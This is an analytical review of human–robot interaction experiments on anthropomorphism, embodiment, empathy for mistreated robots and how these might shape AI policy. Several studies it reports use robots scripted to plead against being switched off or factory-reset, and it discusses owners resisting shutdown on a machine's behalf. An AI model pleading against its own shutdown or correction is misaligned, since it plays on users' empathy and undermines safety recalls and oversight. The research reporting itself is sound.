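# What experiments on how people treat robots predict about AI policy

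## What the experiments measure and how they could bear on policy

Human–robot interaction research studies how people perceive, treat and respond to robots. For about twenty years, researchers have asked people to watch someone mistreat a robot, to hit one themselves, to take instructions from one and to switch one off. These experiments now also serve as evidence about what the public might ask of companies and governments, since machines can talk, plead and keep people company.

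*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching…* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on whether people will switch off a robot that objects. Each participant spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and playing a question game. A voice over the loudspeakers then explained that the data would take some time to save and that the participant could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao called out, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared it would never get light again. Of the 43 people who heard this objection, nearly all of them students, some left the robot on.

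*When a feature becomes a bug* (Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 519 people. Participants read that the manufacturer of their home robot had found a defect and urgently wanted owners to do a factory reset, which would erase the robot's memories. The defect might cause only minor errors, or it might endanger the household. In the story, the robot begs its owner not to do the reset and appeals to their shared history. The participants most inclined to see human traits in non-human things were less willing to do the reset. This matters to product-safety regulators because a recall of this kind works only if owners carry it out.

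### The basic terms

That inclination is called anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. People do this even with machines that don't look like people. *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden* (2026), a paper on how older adults see assistive robots, gives the example of Amazon's Alexa, which many users treat as female because of its name and voice.

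Researchers also use "anthropomorphism" for the human-like face, voice or gestures that a designer gives a robot. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026) argues for separating this design from the inferences users make about the robot. The distinction matters for policy because a company chooses the design and a law can regulate it, but the inference happens in the user's head and varies a good deal from one user to the next. Hromatko and colleagues measured that variation with a questionnaire, asking people, among other things, to what extent the ocean has consciousness and cows have intentions.

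Mind attribution is narrower. It means judging that a thing can feel, or that it can plan and act, which psychologists treat as two separate dimensions. *Experience* is the capacity to feel sensations and emotions; *Evaluating human perceptions of android robot facial expressions* (2025) lists pain, hunger, pleasure, fear and embarrassment. *Agency* is the capacity to think and act, including self-control, planning and decision-making. Someone may believe that a chess program can plan but can't feel pain. Moral consideration, which means counting a thing's interests for their own sake, seems to depend on experience, while willingness to take a machine's advice has more to do with agency. In Nao's plea, the objection suggests a will and the fear suggests feelings, so a participant who leaves the robot on could be responding to either.

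Embodiment means having a physical body, which a robot has and a text chatbot lacks. Physical presence means being in the same room as the person, so a robot on a screen is embodied but not present. Experiments differ in physical presence more than readers would guess from their headlines. Horstmann's participants sat across from a Nao robot, while Hromatko's saw a still picture of a face and read a story.

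Empathy has a cognitive part, recognising what another feels, and an affective part, sharing some of that feeling. Roboticists sometimes use the word for a robot that mirrors a user's expressions. In the experiments on harm and shutdown, it refers to the person's empathy for the robot.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. A team at the University of Milano-Bicocca reviewed 132 papers on human–robot interaction for the journal *BMC Psychology*. According to the Russian regional news agency Архангельск-ИНФО (Arkhangelsk-INFO), which covered the review in November 2026, the team found "emotion" used in three senses: the feelings people attribute to a robot, the feelings a robot displays, and the feelings it stirs in people. "Anthropomorphism" referred both to a robot's humanlike design and to people's inference that it has human qualities, and many papers gave no definitions. Damholdt,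 Quick and colleagues (2023), in *A Scoping Review of HRI Research on 'Anthropomorphism'*, had already traced weak methods in the field to conceptual problems with that word. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* (2022) found that the word was used for at least three processes: interpreting behaviour in terms of mental states, treating a thing as if it were human, and endowing it with a spiritual nature. Two studies can therefore both report that anthropomorphism raised emotion but have measured different things, so anyone who wants to pool them has to check what each one measured.

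### The media equation

Much of the work builds on the 1996 book *The Media Equation*, in which Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass proposed that people apply social rules to computers, televisions and other media without deciding to. In experiments by Nass and others, people treated computers in some of the ways they treat other people. For instance, they applied gender stereotypes to computers with voices and were polite when they gave a computer direct feedback. It was enough for the machine to use language, respond, and fill a role that a person would normally fill.

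Reeves and Nass explained this by evolution. For thousands of years only humans showed rich social behaviour, so human brains never had to learn to tell real social cues from fake ones. In a later paper, Nass and Youngme Moon explained it in terms of attention, saying that the cues draw people's attention to the machine's conversation and away from their knowledge that a computer has no feelings.

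The hypothesis is about how people act, so it can hold even for someone who is polite to a computer and sincerely denies that politeness could matter to it. *When animals cry* (2021) describes a "dual model" of anthropomorphism, in which an automatic process runs alongside a deliberate one, which allows for both the politeness and the denial. If that is right, reminding users that a chatbot is only software may do little to change how they treat it, and their kind treatment of it is poor evidence that they would vote to protect it.

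The hypothesis is hard to apply to switching a robot off, because there is no human custom to carry over. Horstmann and colleagues point out that the nearest equivalents are killing someone and putting someone to sleep. A more basic worry is that some later attempts to repeat the early experiments failed.

### What researchers record

Questionnaires are the most common instrument. In the Godspeed questionnaires, among the best known, people rate a robot on five-point scales between opposite words, such as "awful" and "nice". Separate sets of scales cover anthropomorphism, animacy (how alive the robot seems), likeability and perceived intelligence. The questionnaires are cheap and work with any robot. But a researcher cannot tell from a rating of 4 for "alive" whether the person is stating a belief about the robot or describing an impression, as one might call a painting lively. The scale's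 upper limit can also hide differences between robots. Horstmann's participants gave Nao an average of 4.47 out of 5 for likeability, which leaves little room for a more likeable robot to score higher.

Researchers have not agreed on one set of questions. *The human-robot interaction scale database* (2026) lists more than thirty scales, including five for anthropomorphism, four for mind perception, and others for moral concern and for robots' rights and responsibilities.

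Bodily arousal is harder to fake. It rose when people watched a video of someone torturing Pleo, a toy-like dinosaur robot. Arousal shows that something in the video affected the viewer, but it does not distinguish pity from disgust or surprise, so researchers also ask viewers what they felt. Brain scans are somewhat more informative because researchers can compare responses to a mistreated human with responses to a mistreated robot. In one such study, the two produced similar patterns of activity in limbic structures, which are involved in emotion. Similar activity does not necessarily mean equal concern, and a person in a scanner cannot act on what they see.

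Researchers get closer to behaviour by measuring hesitation time, which is how long a person takes to comply with an instruction. Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, describe the usual interpretation, that a long pause might reflect empathy for the robot or even a belief that it is sentient. They wanted more than timings, so they told participants to hit a humanoid robot, stopped them once they had stood up to do it, and interviewed them about what they were thinking and feeling.

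Hesitation times need cautious interpretation because people pause for many reasons. Horstmann and colleagues timed the gap from the end of the announcement, or of the robot's plea, to the first push of the button, and they attributed the longest gaps to puzzlement rather than distress. The button was also awkward to use, and 35 of the 71 people who tried to switch Nao off needed more than one attempt. People who left the robot on have no hesitation time, so the average leaves out the participants who were most reluctant.

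Measuring refusal avoids most of these problems, because the person either switches the robot off or does not, and that is the outcome that matters to a regulator. But refusal does not show why the person refused. Some of Horstmann's participants who spared Nao wrote that they pitied it. Others were curious about what it would do next, were afraid of pressing something wrong, or noted that they had the choice. Participants also disagreed about whether the announcement had been a request or a free choice, and the average answer fell almost exactly in the middle of the scale. A study that asks people what they *would* do, as Hromatko's did with a slider from 0 to 10, measures their predictions rather than their behaviour.

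### Hidden operators and helpful participants

An experimenter in another room listened to the conversation and chose Nao's lines from a script. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method. It lets them give every participant nearly the same robot and study abilities that the robot does not have. It also requires some deception. Horstmann and colleagues told participants that they were testing a new algorithm, that the cameras were there to record the robot's mistakes, and that the instructor had gone to check a data transfer and could neither see nor hear them. Such a study measures how people respond to a machine that appears to act by itself. Whether they would respond the same way to a real product depends on how well it maintains that appearance.

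The other standing worry is that participants guess what the experimenter hopes to find and act accordingly, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. When a robot begs for its life, participants can guess much of the hypothesis, and a cooperative student might act to confirm it.

In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) tested whether participants change their responses to match what they think researchers expect. They told some of their 2,252 participants what result the researchers expected. In one experiment, people divided a dollar with a stranger. Of those told that people would give more, 57% took generosity to be the hypothesis, compared with 14% of those told nothing. The first group gave 35 cents on average and the second gave 32, a difference well within chance. The other two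 experiments, which used a moral dilemma and an exercise meant to change attitudes to a group, had similar results. Woodley and colleagues conclude that demand alone is unlikely to explain effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations in studies of this type.

This is reassuring for online studies like Hromatko's, but less so for laboratory experiments with robots. The same paper cites a meta-analysis of mostly in-person student samples, which are common in robot experiments, that found a small demand effect of about 0.21 standard deviations. Participants may also defer to the researcher without guessing the hypothesis. *Lessons Learned About Designing and Conducting Studies From HRI Experts* (2022) notes that when a researcher and a robot give different instructions, people typically follow the researcher. That would make them less likely to grant the robot's plea, so the two biases partly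 offset each other, by an unknown amount. Small samples make these effects harder to separate. Horstmann's experiment had 85 participants across four versions, or about 21 per version, and *Drawing parallels in human–other interactions* (2019) faults the field in general for weak experimental control and low statistical power.

### From a cue to a rule

To get from a laboratory to a legislature one needs a chain of inference. A machine gives off a *cue*, such as a face or a plea. The person *attributes a mind* to it, *feels* something on its behalf, and *acts* on the feeling. Enough people then make a *public demand*, and a company or government responds with a *rule*. Each link can fail:

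1. Cue to attributed mind. People do not reason their way to the view that a robot has a mind; according to *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function* (2018), the judgement depends on how the robot appears to them and how they feel towards it. That makes the link quick, and also unreliable. Hromatko and colleagues varied the robot's face from fully human to plainly mechanical, and willingness to reset it did not change.
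2. Attributed mind to feeling. A person can grant a machine a great deal of agency and feel nothing for it, or feel threatened.
3. Feeling to act. In the reset study, more empathetic people expected more discomfort but were no less willing to go ahead. The link was not dead, since people who expected more discomfort were on the whole less willing (a correlation of −0.46). It was loose.
4. Act to public demand. Sparing a robot costs a participant nothing and commits them to nothing. Laboratory experiments stop before this point, and what lies beyond it has to come from surveys and from real cases.
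5. Public demand to rule. Lawmakers have other priorities and hear from other interests, and they may also adopt a rule about machines for reasons that have nothing to do with anyone's sympathy.

Suppose each of the five links in this chain were a correlation of 0.5, which is strong by the standards of psychology, and nothing else connected the first cue to the final rule. The correlation between the cue and the rule would then be 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. But average attitudes don't determine political outcomes. A few thousand people who care intensely about one machine can organise, and a company may give way to them even if the typical user is indifferent.

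This could create three kinds of policy pressure, only some of which depend on the whole chain. Demands for rules on how people may treat machines, or on what status machines have, depend on every link. The most far-reaching of these demands is for legal personhood, the status of holding rights and duties in law, as companies do. Changes in user trust depend on much less of the chain. If a human-like manner leads people to rely on a machine more than its performance warrants, the harm occurs whether or not anyone campaigns about it, and regulators have to deal with it. The third pressure is people resisting a machine's shutdown or modification on its behalf, which can begin with a single owner who disregards a recall notice.

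## Whether a physical body makes people see a mind

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animated film in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 viewers to write down what happened. All but one wrote about living things, usually people, with motives and quarrels. The shapes had no faces, limbs or voices, so viewers had only the movements to judge from.

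A robot without a face can have a similar effect. Researchers had a hidden operator steer a wheeled trash barrel around two crowded campus dining areas over eight lunchtimes. Some of its movements drew diners into clear exchanges with it, both friendly and unfriendly. A barrel that rolls up to a table and stops can seem to have noticed that someone has finished eating. People online have also mourned an industrial robotic arm that seemed to die. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Responsible Personalisation* that people may more readily see a robot's behaviour as intentional or caring when the robot has a body and adapts to them.

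Movement can lead people to see a mind in something, even in shapes on a screen, as in Heider and Simmel's film. It is less obvious what a physical body adds.

### Shape, body and presence

Claims about a robot's "body" can refer to its human-like shape, to the mere fact that it has a body, or to its presence in the room. Researchers need a different comparison to measure each one:

| Comparison | What differs |
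|---|---|
| A humanoid robot and a mechanical-looking robot, both in the room | Shape |
| A video of a real robot and an animated character, both on a screen | Having a body |
| A robot in the room and the same robot on video | Presence |
| A humanoid robot in the room and a text chatbot | Shape, body, presence and usually voice |

If people respond differently to a humanoid robot than to a text chatbot, a researcher can't tell from that comparison whether the robot's body or its presence in the room caused the difference. Many papers also use "embodiment" for both, so the word in a paper's title doesn't show which one the experiment varied.

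### Robots in the room and robots on a screen

Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) tested whether a robot's physical presence changes how people treat it. Participants moved books around with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. When the robot asked them to throw books in the trash, more people complied if it was in the room, according to the review *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019). People also gave the robot more personal space when it was in the room, but they readily greeted it and cooperated with its ordinary requests in both versions.

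This is good evidence that a robot's physical presence changes how people behave, but weaker evidence that it makes them see a mind in the robot. Someone might throw a book away because the robot seems to know what it wants, but they might also do it because refusing a machine two metres away feels awkward, or because they assume the experimenter has approved the request.

*The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* more carefully separates the effect of a robot's presence from the effects of its advice, voice and appearance. In this study, 100 people solved puzzles. One group got no advice, and another got random advice from the robot. The other three groups got personalised advice from the robot's voice alone, a video of the robot, or the robot in the room. According to Andriella and colleagues, people learned more from the robot in the room than from the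 voice or the video. Since all three groups got personalised advice, the robot's presence is the most likely explanation. Again, though, the study measured learning, and people can learn well from a tutor without thinking that it feels anything.

Studies of empathy bear more directly on whether a physical body makes people see a mind. Seo and colleagues (2015) compared people's empathy for a physical robot with their empathy for a simulated one. *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (Darwesh, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as a sign that people may empathize more with the physical robot. Kwak and colleagues found that children were significantly more empathetic towards a robot than towards its on-screen counterpart. Neither comparison shows whether the robot's body or its presence in the room was responsible, because the simulated robots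 lacked both.

*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experimental works. Robots in the room were more persuasive than robots on a screen, and people viewed them more positively. This held whether the screen showed a video of the same robot or a virtual character, and people responded to a real robot and a virtual agent in the same way when both were on screens. Li concluded that the effect came from the robot's physical presence rather than from its having a body.

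Kidd and Breazeal had reached a different view in *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions*. They found that people reacted differently to a robot than to an animated character, and they concluded from a second study that people would react similarly to the robot even if it were somewhere else. On that account, the difference comes from the robot being a real object. Li's survey covers far more experiments, but it compares the direction of their results without pooling the effect sizes.

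The same weakness affects the most favourable summary of the evidence. Deng and colleagues reviewed 65 studies published from 2003 to 2017 and classed the effect of a physical body as entirely positive in 63.1%, neutral in 15.4%, mostly or entirely negative in 6.1%, and mixed but leaning positive in the rest. Of the 57 studies that measured how people perceived the machine, 43 favoured the physical robot, 7 found no difference and 7 found the opposite. A tally like this gives a tiny effect the same weight as a large one. It also combines outcomes such as liking, trust and perceived intelligence, most of which a person can report without attributing any feelings to a robot.

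Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, pooled effect sizes only from studies that compared the same type of robot in the room and on a screen or in virtual reality. For anthropomorphism, they combined 11 studies with 642 people and found a correlation of about −0.01 between the kind of presentation and how human-like people found the robot. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.15, so a large effect is unlikely. They also found no significant difference in social presence, the sense of dealing with a real social actor. That estimate came from nine studies with 376 people, and its interval ran from −0.41 to 0.16, so a sizable effect is still possible.

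The meta-analysis casts serious doubt on the claim that presence makes people see a robot as more human-like, and less doubt on the claim that presence makes a robot feel like company. Results also varied between studies more than chance would explain, which suggests that presence matters only in some settings. An earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues found that physical robots had an advantage on observed behaviour but not on questionnaires, which would fit Bainbridge's experiment. Esterwood and colleagues looked for the same split in their data on engagement and did not find it, although they had only five studies of each type.

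### When a body makes no difference or does harm

*Too good to be true* (2024) reports an experiment in which a human or a robot offered people a free cookie, either in person or on a screen. In one analysis, the odds that people would accept the human's offer were 5.46 times higher in person than on a screen. Physical presence made no significant difference to whether people accepted the robot's offer. On a screen, the odds of acceptance were 2.91 times higher for the robot than for the human. The lack of a significant presence effect for the robot suggests that people don't apply the social rules they follow with other people to every machine in the room with them.

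A body can also raise expectations that the robot fails to meet. Lee and colleagues (2006) found in one experiment that people judged a physical robot more positively than a screen character. In a second experiment, the robot could not respond to touch, and having a body had negative effects. People expect to be able to touch something that looks like a pet or a toy, but not a character on a screen. Powers and colleagues found that people remembered less of a conversation with a real robot than of one with a virtual robot, perhaps because the machine distracted them.

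Esterwood and other researchers have since argued in *Science Robotics* that the field should ask when, where and for whom a body matters, rather than whether it does. Lionel Robert, a co-author, suggests in a University of Michigan article about the paper (Hindi, 2026, *Do robots need bodies?*) that physical presence may not matter for tasks that depend on verbal cues or persuasion, but he adds, "We really do not know yet". A robot does have to be present for work in which it hands people objects or they stand near its moving arm.

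### How much a human-like body counts

*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) reports an experiment that tested whether a body matters more than other features, such as expressing emotion, which none of the comparisons above shows. In the experiment, 1,163 people in the United States read descriptions of "artificial beings" in pairs. Each person saw 13 pairs and chose which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm.

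The method, called a conjoint experiment, comes mostly from market research. The descriptions varied on 11 features, such as autonomy, intelligence and body, and each participant saw seven of these features. A computer set every feature of each being at random, so beings with human-like bodies were no more likely than others to express emotions or to cooperate with people. Across some 30,000 descriptions, the other features balance out. If participants choose beings with human-like bodies more often than beings with no body, the body must be the reason. The difference between the two rates is the feature's effect.

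This solves a problem in experiments with real machines. A humanoid robot usually also talks, moves and seems clever, and people respond to its body and these other traits together.

Every feature raised moral consideration. The table gives the effect of each feature at its highest level, compared with its absence unless otherwise noted.

| Feature | Increase in how often people chose the being (percentage points) |
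|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Human-like physical body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Autonomy | 10.6 |
| Complexity of its program | 9.1 |
| Intelligence ("to a great extent" rather than "somewhat") | 8.4 |
| Robot-like physical body | 6.6 |

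People also chose a being made for social companionship 8 to 12 points more often than one made for business, entertainment or scientific experiments.

A robot-like body added 6.6 points over no body, and making the body human-like added another 9.3, so more than half of the effect of a human-like body came from its shape. Physical presence played no part, since every being was only described on a screen.

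Earlier experiments on robots' shape mostly had similar results. Ladak and colleagues cite two of them. Nijssen and colleagues found that people were less willing to sacrifice a human-like robot than a mechanical one in moral dilemmas, and Küster and colleagues found that people thought it worse to harm a humanoid robot than an animal-like one. In the reset study by Hromatko and colleagues, however, a more human face did not make people less willing to erase the robot's memories. Perhaps the face added little because the robot's pleading had already made people reluctant.

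Ladak and colleagues doubt that the body works by making people see a mind, because the descriptions already told participants about emotions and other signs of a mind, and the body had an additional effect. They suggest that people may favour things that look like themselves. If so, people might protect a machine with a human-like body even if they don't believe it feels anything, and the link from attributed mind to feeling would matter less for humanoid robots than it seems to.

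The design limits what one can conclude about policy. Participants had to choose one being from each pair, so even someone who thinks harming any machine is fine contributed 13 answers. The effects therefore measure which machines people prioritize, not how many people think any of them deserves protection. The word "harm" might also make people think of kicking a robot more readily than deleting a program. Ladak and colleagues checked this with 20 more people, who mostly understood the word broadly and gave reasons that concerned the beings themselves. The choices were also hypothetical. In a survey closer to policy, Lima and colleagues found no difference between the rights people would give to "robots" and to "AIs".

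### The same language model with and without a body

Researchers can now compare a robot with a chatbot more cleanly, because the same large language model can run both. Darwesh and colleagues used GPT-4o to run Pepper, a humanoid robot, and a laptop chatbot that also spoke aloud. Their 60 participants first read about Katie Banks, a fictional young woman with family and money troubles, and then talked about her with one of the two machines. The researchers instructed the model to be empathetic in half the conversations and neutral in the other half. Afterwards, participants said how many hours they would volunteer to stuff envelopes for Katie's fundraiser.

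| Machine | Empathetic tone | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 3.4 hours | 4.0 hours |
| Chatbot | 4.6 hours | 3.0 hours |

Neither the body nor the tone made a significant difference. Ratings of the machine's likeability, its social presence and people's trust in it did not differ significantly either.

That is a null result on a slightly different question, because the experiment measured sympathy for Katie. People might pity Pepper and still not volunteer for her. With 30 people per machine, the experiment was also too small to have a good chance of detecting a difference below about 0.7 standard deviations. The published figures for the main test are also doubtful, because they fit a sample of 30 people rather than 60. The attempt to vary the tone seems to have failed too, since participants rated the neutral versions as slightly more empathetic than the empathetic ones.

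Nandanwar, Mishra and colleagues (2026) similarly compared a physical robot with a virtual agent, for storytelling, and reached the opposite conclusion in *Embodiment matters in LLM-driven interactive storytelling*. There are too few comparisons of this kind to treat either result as settled.

### Minds without bodies

People can see a mind in a text chatbot, which has no body. Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming (2024) asked a stratified sample of 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT could be conscious, and whether it could plan, reason and feel emotions. According to the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, two-thirds thought that it had some degree of consciousness. People who used ChatGPT more were more likely to think so.

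The two-thirds figure includes everyone who answered above 1 on a scale from 1, for "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100. It therefore counts someone who chose 5, who was allowing for the possibility of conscious experience rather than expressing belief in it. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* also reports the researchers' caveat that non-experts do not understand consciousness as a neuroscientist or psychologist would. The link between using ChatGPT and seeing a mind in it could run in either direction, because people who already see a mind in it may enjoy talking to it more.

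Colombatto concluded that "a conversation alone can lead us to think" that a very different kind of agent has a mind. The survey can't prove this because it had no comparison group assigned not to talk to ChatGPT. But it does rule out the claim that people see minds only in machines with bodies, since most participants allowed at least some chance that ChatGPT, which has no face or physical presence, has experiences.

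Other research identifies which parts of a conversation make a chatbot seem conscious. In a survey described in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, a chatbot's expressions of emotion and reflections on itself did more to make it seem conscious than its apparent knowledge did. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives examples of such cues, including phrases such as "I might be wrong", emotional tone and references to a personal past. This is a problem for companies, because admitting uncertainty makes a chatbot more honest about its answers but can also make it seem more conscious. However, a cue that persuades one person can put another off.

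Even people with technical expertise can see a mind in a chatbot. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA, the company's internal conversational system, was sentient, largely because of how it discussed emotions and itself. Google rejected the claim. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they acknowledged had none, most consistently when the system produced language and responded to what they wrote. The media equation predicts this pattern.

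Language can therefore produce much of the effect that people attribute to bodies. In the conjoint experiment, fluent human language added 11.3 points and a robot-like body added 6.6. Expressing emotions, which a chatbot can do in text, added more than even a human-like body. The users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o had known it only as a chatbot. If lawmakers are worried about people seeing minds in machines, a rule that covered only robots would miss most of the problem.

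A physical body seems to affect how people act around a machine more than what they believe about it. People keep their distance from a robot in the room and are more likely to go along with its odd requests, even though pooled ratings show no sign that they find it more human-like. They also give a machine somewhat more moral weight if it has a human-like shape, whether or not they think it has a mind. Researchers can also study sympathy by having people watch a robot flinch, break or go limp, which they can't do with a text chatbot.

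## What people feel when they watch a robot being hurt

Pleo, the toy dinosaur from the torture video, is roughly the size of a small dog and purrs when someone strokes it. Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2013), in *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, showed 40 people two videos of it. In one, a hand caresses the dinosaur, which purrs and wags its tail. In the other, according to The Verge's *The robots are coming, but will we love them?* (2013), the same hand wraps Pleo's head in plastic, batters its body and strangles it with a makeshift noose while it roars and flails. (The robot ethicist Kate Darling used the same toy in a workshop on whether people would hurt one themselves.)

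The researchers measured arousal by skin conductance, which rises when people sweat under stress. Viewers were more aroused during the torture video. Afterwards they reported more negative feelings and fewer positive ones, and they expressed concern for the robot. Everyone watched both videos, so the difference can't come from some people sweating more or giving more negative ratings than others.

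However, the experiment compares cruelty with kindness towards one robot, and cruelty and choking noises are unpleasant whatever the victim. We would need a comparison with other victims to tell how much of the viewers' distress was concern for the robot.

Some of the viewers had played with Pleo for ten minutes beforehand and the others had never seen it, but this made no difference. Sympathy for a robot apparently doesn't require knowing it, though ten minutes is far too short to create the attachment an owner might form over years.

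### Comparing the robot with a human

In the next experiment, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Schulte and colleagues scanned the brains of 14 people (*Neural correlates of empathy towards robots*, 2013). The participants watched videos of a woman, the robot Pleo and a green box, each treated either affectionately or violently. Affection towards the woman and the robot produced similar brain responses, as Bushwick reports in *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*. Violence also produced similar limbic responses, but other differences in brain activity suggested more concern for the woman.

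The box videos were a control, meant to show how the brain responds to violence without a victim. According to The Verge, brain activity did not differ significantly between the box videos and the others. Rosenthal-von der Pütten suspected a flaw in the videos, because one participant had felt sorry for the torturer, who seemed to hurt her hand on the box. That is plausible, and a study of 14 people could also miss a real difference. But without a clear difference between responses to the robot and the box, the scans are weak evidence that viewers saw the robot as a victim.

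In *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) studied the timing of brain responses. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, to within thousandths of a second. Fifteen students looked at photographs of human and robot hands in everyday accidents, such as a knife cutting a finger, and at matching photographs with the knife slightly to one side.

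From 350 to 500 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, pain made a significant difference to the response only for human hands. From 500 to 650 milliseconds, painful photographs produced a larger response than harmless ones for both kinds of hand. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to take a robot's perspective, so their empathy is weaker at first. However, a significant effect for human hands alone doesn't establish that responses to the two kinds of hand differed, and the direct test of that difference was not significant (p = 0.079). The robot hand also had the same basic shape as a human one, so the students may have been responding partly to the sight of a knife in a hand.

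*Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain* (Chin, Haring and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with faces. Thirty-nine students saw human and robot faces, some with a needle piercing them, and rated how much pain each face was feeling. They gave human faces higher ratings even when nothing was touching the face, and the needle raised the ratings by about the same amount for both. The gap therefore seems to reflect a general readiness to see feeling in a human face, rather than a weaker reaction to a robot's injury.

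The researchers also measured activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and found no difference between human and robot faces. This is weak evidence that the brain treats the two alike, because they also found no difference between injured and uninjured faces, even human ones.

### Which robots people feel sorry for

In one of the field's most cited studies, Riek and colleagues (2009) asked people how sorry they felt for mistreated robots that ranged from mechanical to human-like. People felt sorrier for the human-like ones. Researchers usually describe this as a finding about empathy, but Tolj, Neef and Bruno (2026), in *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction*, relay an objection that the question measures sympathy, which is concern for someone without necessarily sharing their feelings. Sympathy is probably more useful for predicting what people will want done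 about robots.

Mattiassi, Sarrica and colleagues (2021), in *What do humans feel with mistreated humans, animals, robots, and objects?*, used the same question with a wider range of victims. They showed 163 Italian students two-second clips of someone pushing, kicking or throwing each one. The students also rated what they imagined the victim was feeling, on nine-point scales:

| Victim | Mood (1 = unhappy, 9 = happy) | Arousal (1 = relaxed, 9 = activated) |
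|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.13 | 5.72 |
| Human | 4.23 | 4.22 |
| Animal-like robot | 4.39 | 3.74 |
| Human-like robot | 4.66 | 3.37 |
| Machine-like robot | 5.31 | 2.57 |
| Smartphone | 5.21 | 2.56 |
| Rubik's cube | 5.31 | 2.73 |

The students' reactions to the robots with legs fell between their reactions to the human and to the objects, and were closer to the human on mood. The machine-like robot, which looked like a cross between a Roomba and a Mars rover, drew no stronger a reaction than a Rubik's cube. The students felt mild sorrow for the robots. On a six-point scale, women averaged 2.84 for the animal-like robot and men 2.09, and both averaged below 1.5 for the machine-like one.

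The exact gaps deserve little weight, because the clips showed different actions and their order affected the ratings. Students who saw the clips in one order rated the human's arousal at 5.17, while those who saw them in another order rated it at 2.88, a larger difference than any gap between the human and a robot in the table. The cat's top ranking looks more reliable, since the students also felt sorrier for it than for the human. Mattiassi and colleagues think people saw the cat as having no control over what was happening to it. If so, a machine that looks helpless may attract more sympathy than one that looks human.

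People don't always feel more sympathy for robots they think are more conscious. Küster and colleagues (2020) showed people YouTube videos of robots being tested. According to Tolj and colleagues' summary of the results, viewers rated an animal-like robot that opened a door as more conscious than a humanoid one, but thought the humanoid deserved more compassion.

Outside the laboratory, the type of robot seems to matter less. Tolj and colleagues used six language-analysis tools to classify the tone of 103,413 YouTube comments on 13 videos of people kicking, shoving, mocking or otherwise mistreating robots. The robots were humanoid, animal-like or delivery robots, which are essentially carts with lights for eyes. Among the 27,427 comments that all six tools classified the same way, most were negative for every type of robot, and tone was almost unrelated to type (Cramér's V of 0.03, where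 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Commenters wrote "poor Austin" 224 times about a delivery robot of that name.

This doesn't refute Riek's finding. People who feel nothing for a cart are unlikely to comment on it, so the comments would look similar even if far fewer viewers cared about the cart. "Negative" is also a loose category. The researchers told three of the six tools to count jokes about robots taking revenge as negative. Still, sympathetic phrases dominated the comments that all six tools labeled negative.

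### A spider, a two-legged robot and a humanoid

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, come closest to connecting these feelings with policy, because they asked viewers what rules they wanted. They recruited 201 people through Prolific, an online research panel, and randomly assigned each to watch one of three videos, all about 35 seconds long. Software tracked the viewers' facial expressions through their webcams. Afterwards they rated their feelings and wrote about whether the treatment was acceptable and whether society should protect robots.

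| | Spider | Two-Foot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people do to the robot | Break off its legs one by one | Kick and push it until it falls | Strike, shove and taunt it |
| Perceived humanness | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions per viewer | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Both more human-like robots made people angrier than the spider did, by more than half a standard deviation. Which robot people saw accounted for about 8% of the variation in their anger, so most of the variation came from differences between the viewers.

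People's proposals also differed depending on which robot they saw. Those who saw the spider mostly argued about property. One wrote, "Robots already have protection. It's called 'property law'." Those who saw the two-legged robot more often wanted individuals, companies and governments to share responsibility for how people treat robots, and many thought special laws might become necessary later. The Unitree robot divided people most. One asked, "You wouldn't give protection to a toaster, would you?", while others wanted protection like that for animals, or criminal penalties.

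Yang and colleagues conclude that a human-like design makes people want to protect robots, and they recommend different rules for different kinds of robot. The experiment can't support that much, because the three videos differ in the abuse as well as in the robot. Someone pulling the legs off a spider robot might be testing whether it can still walk, as several viewers assumed, but taunting is hard to see as a test. People may have been angrier about the other two videos because the humans in them behaved like bullies. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to show the same abuse against each robot, preferably in several videos.

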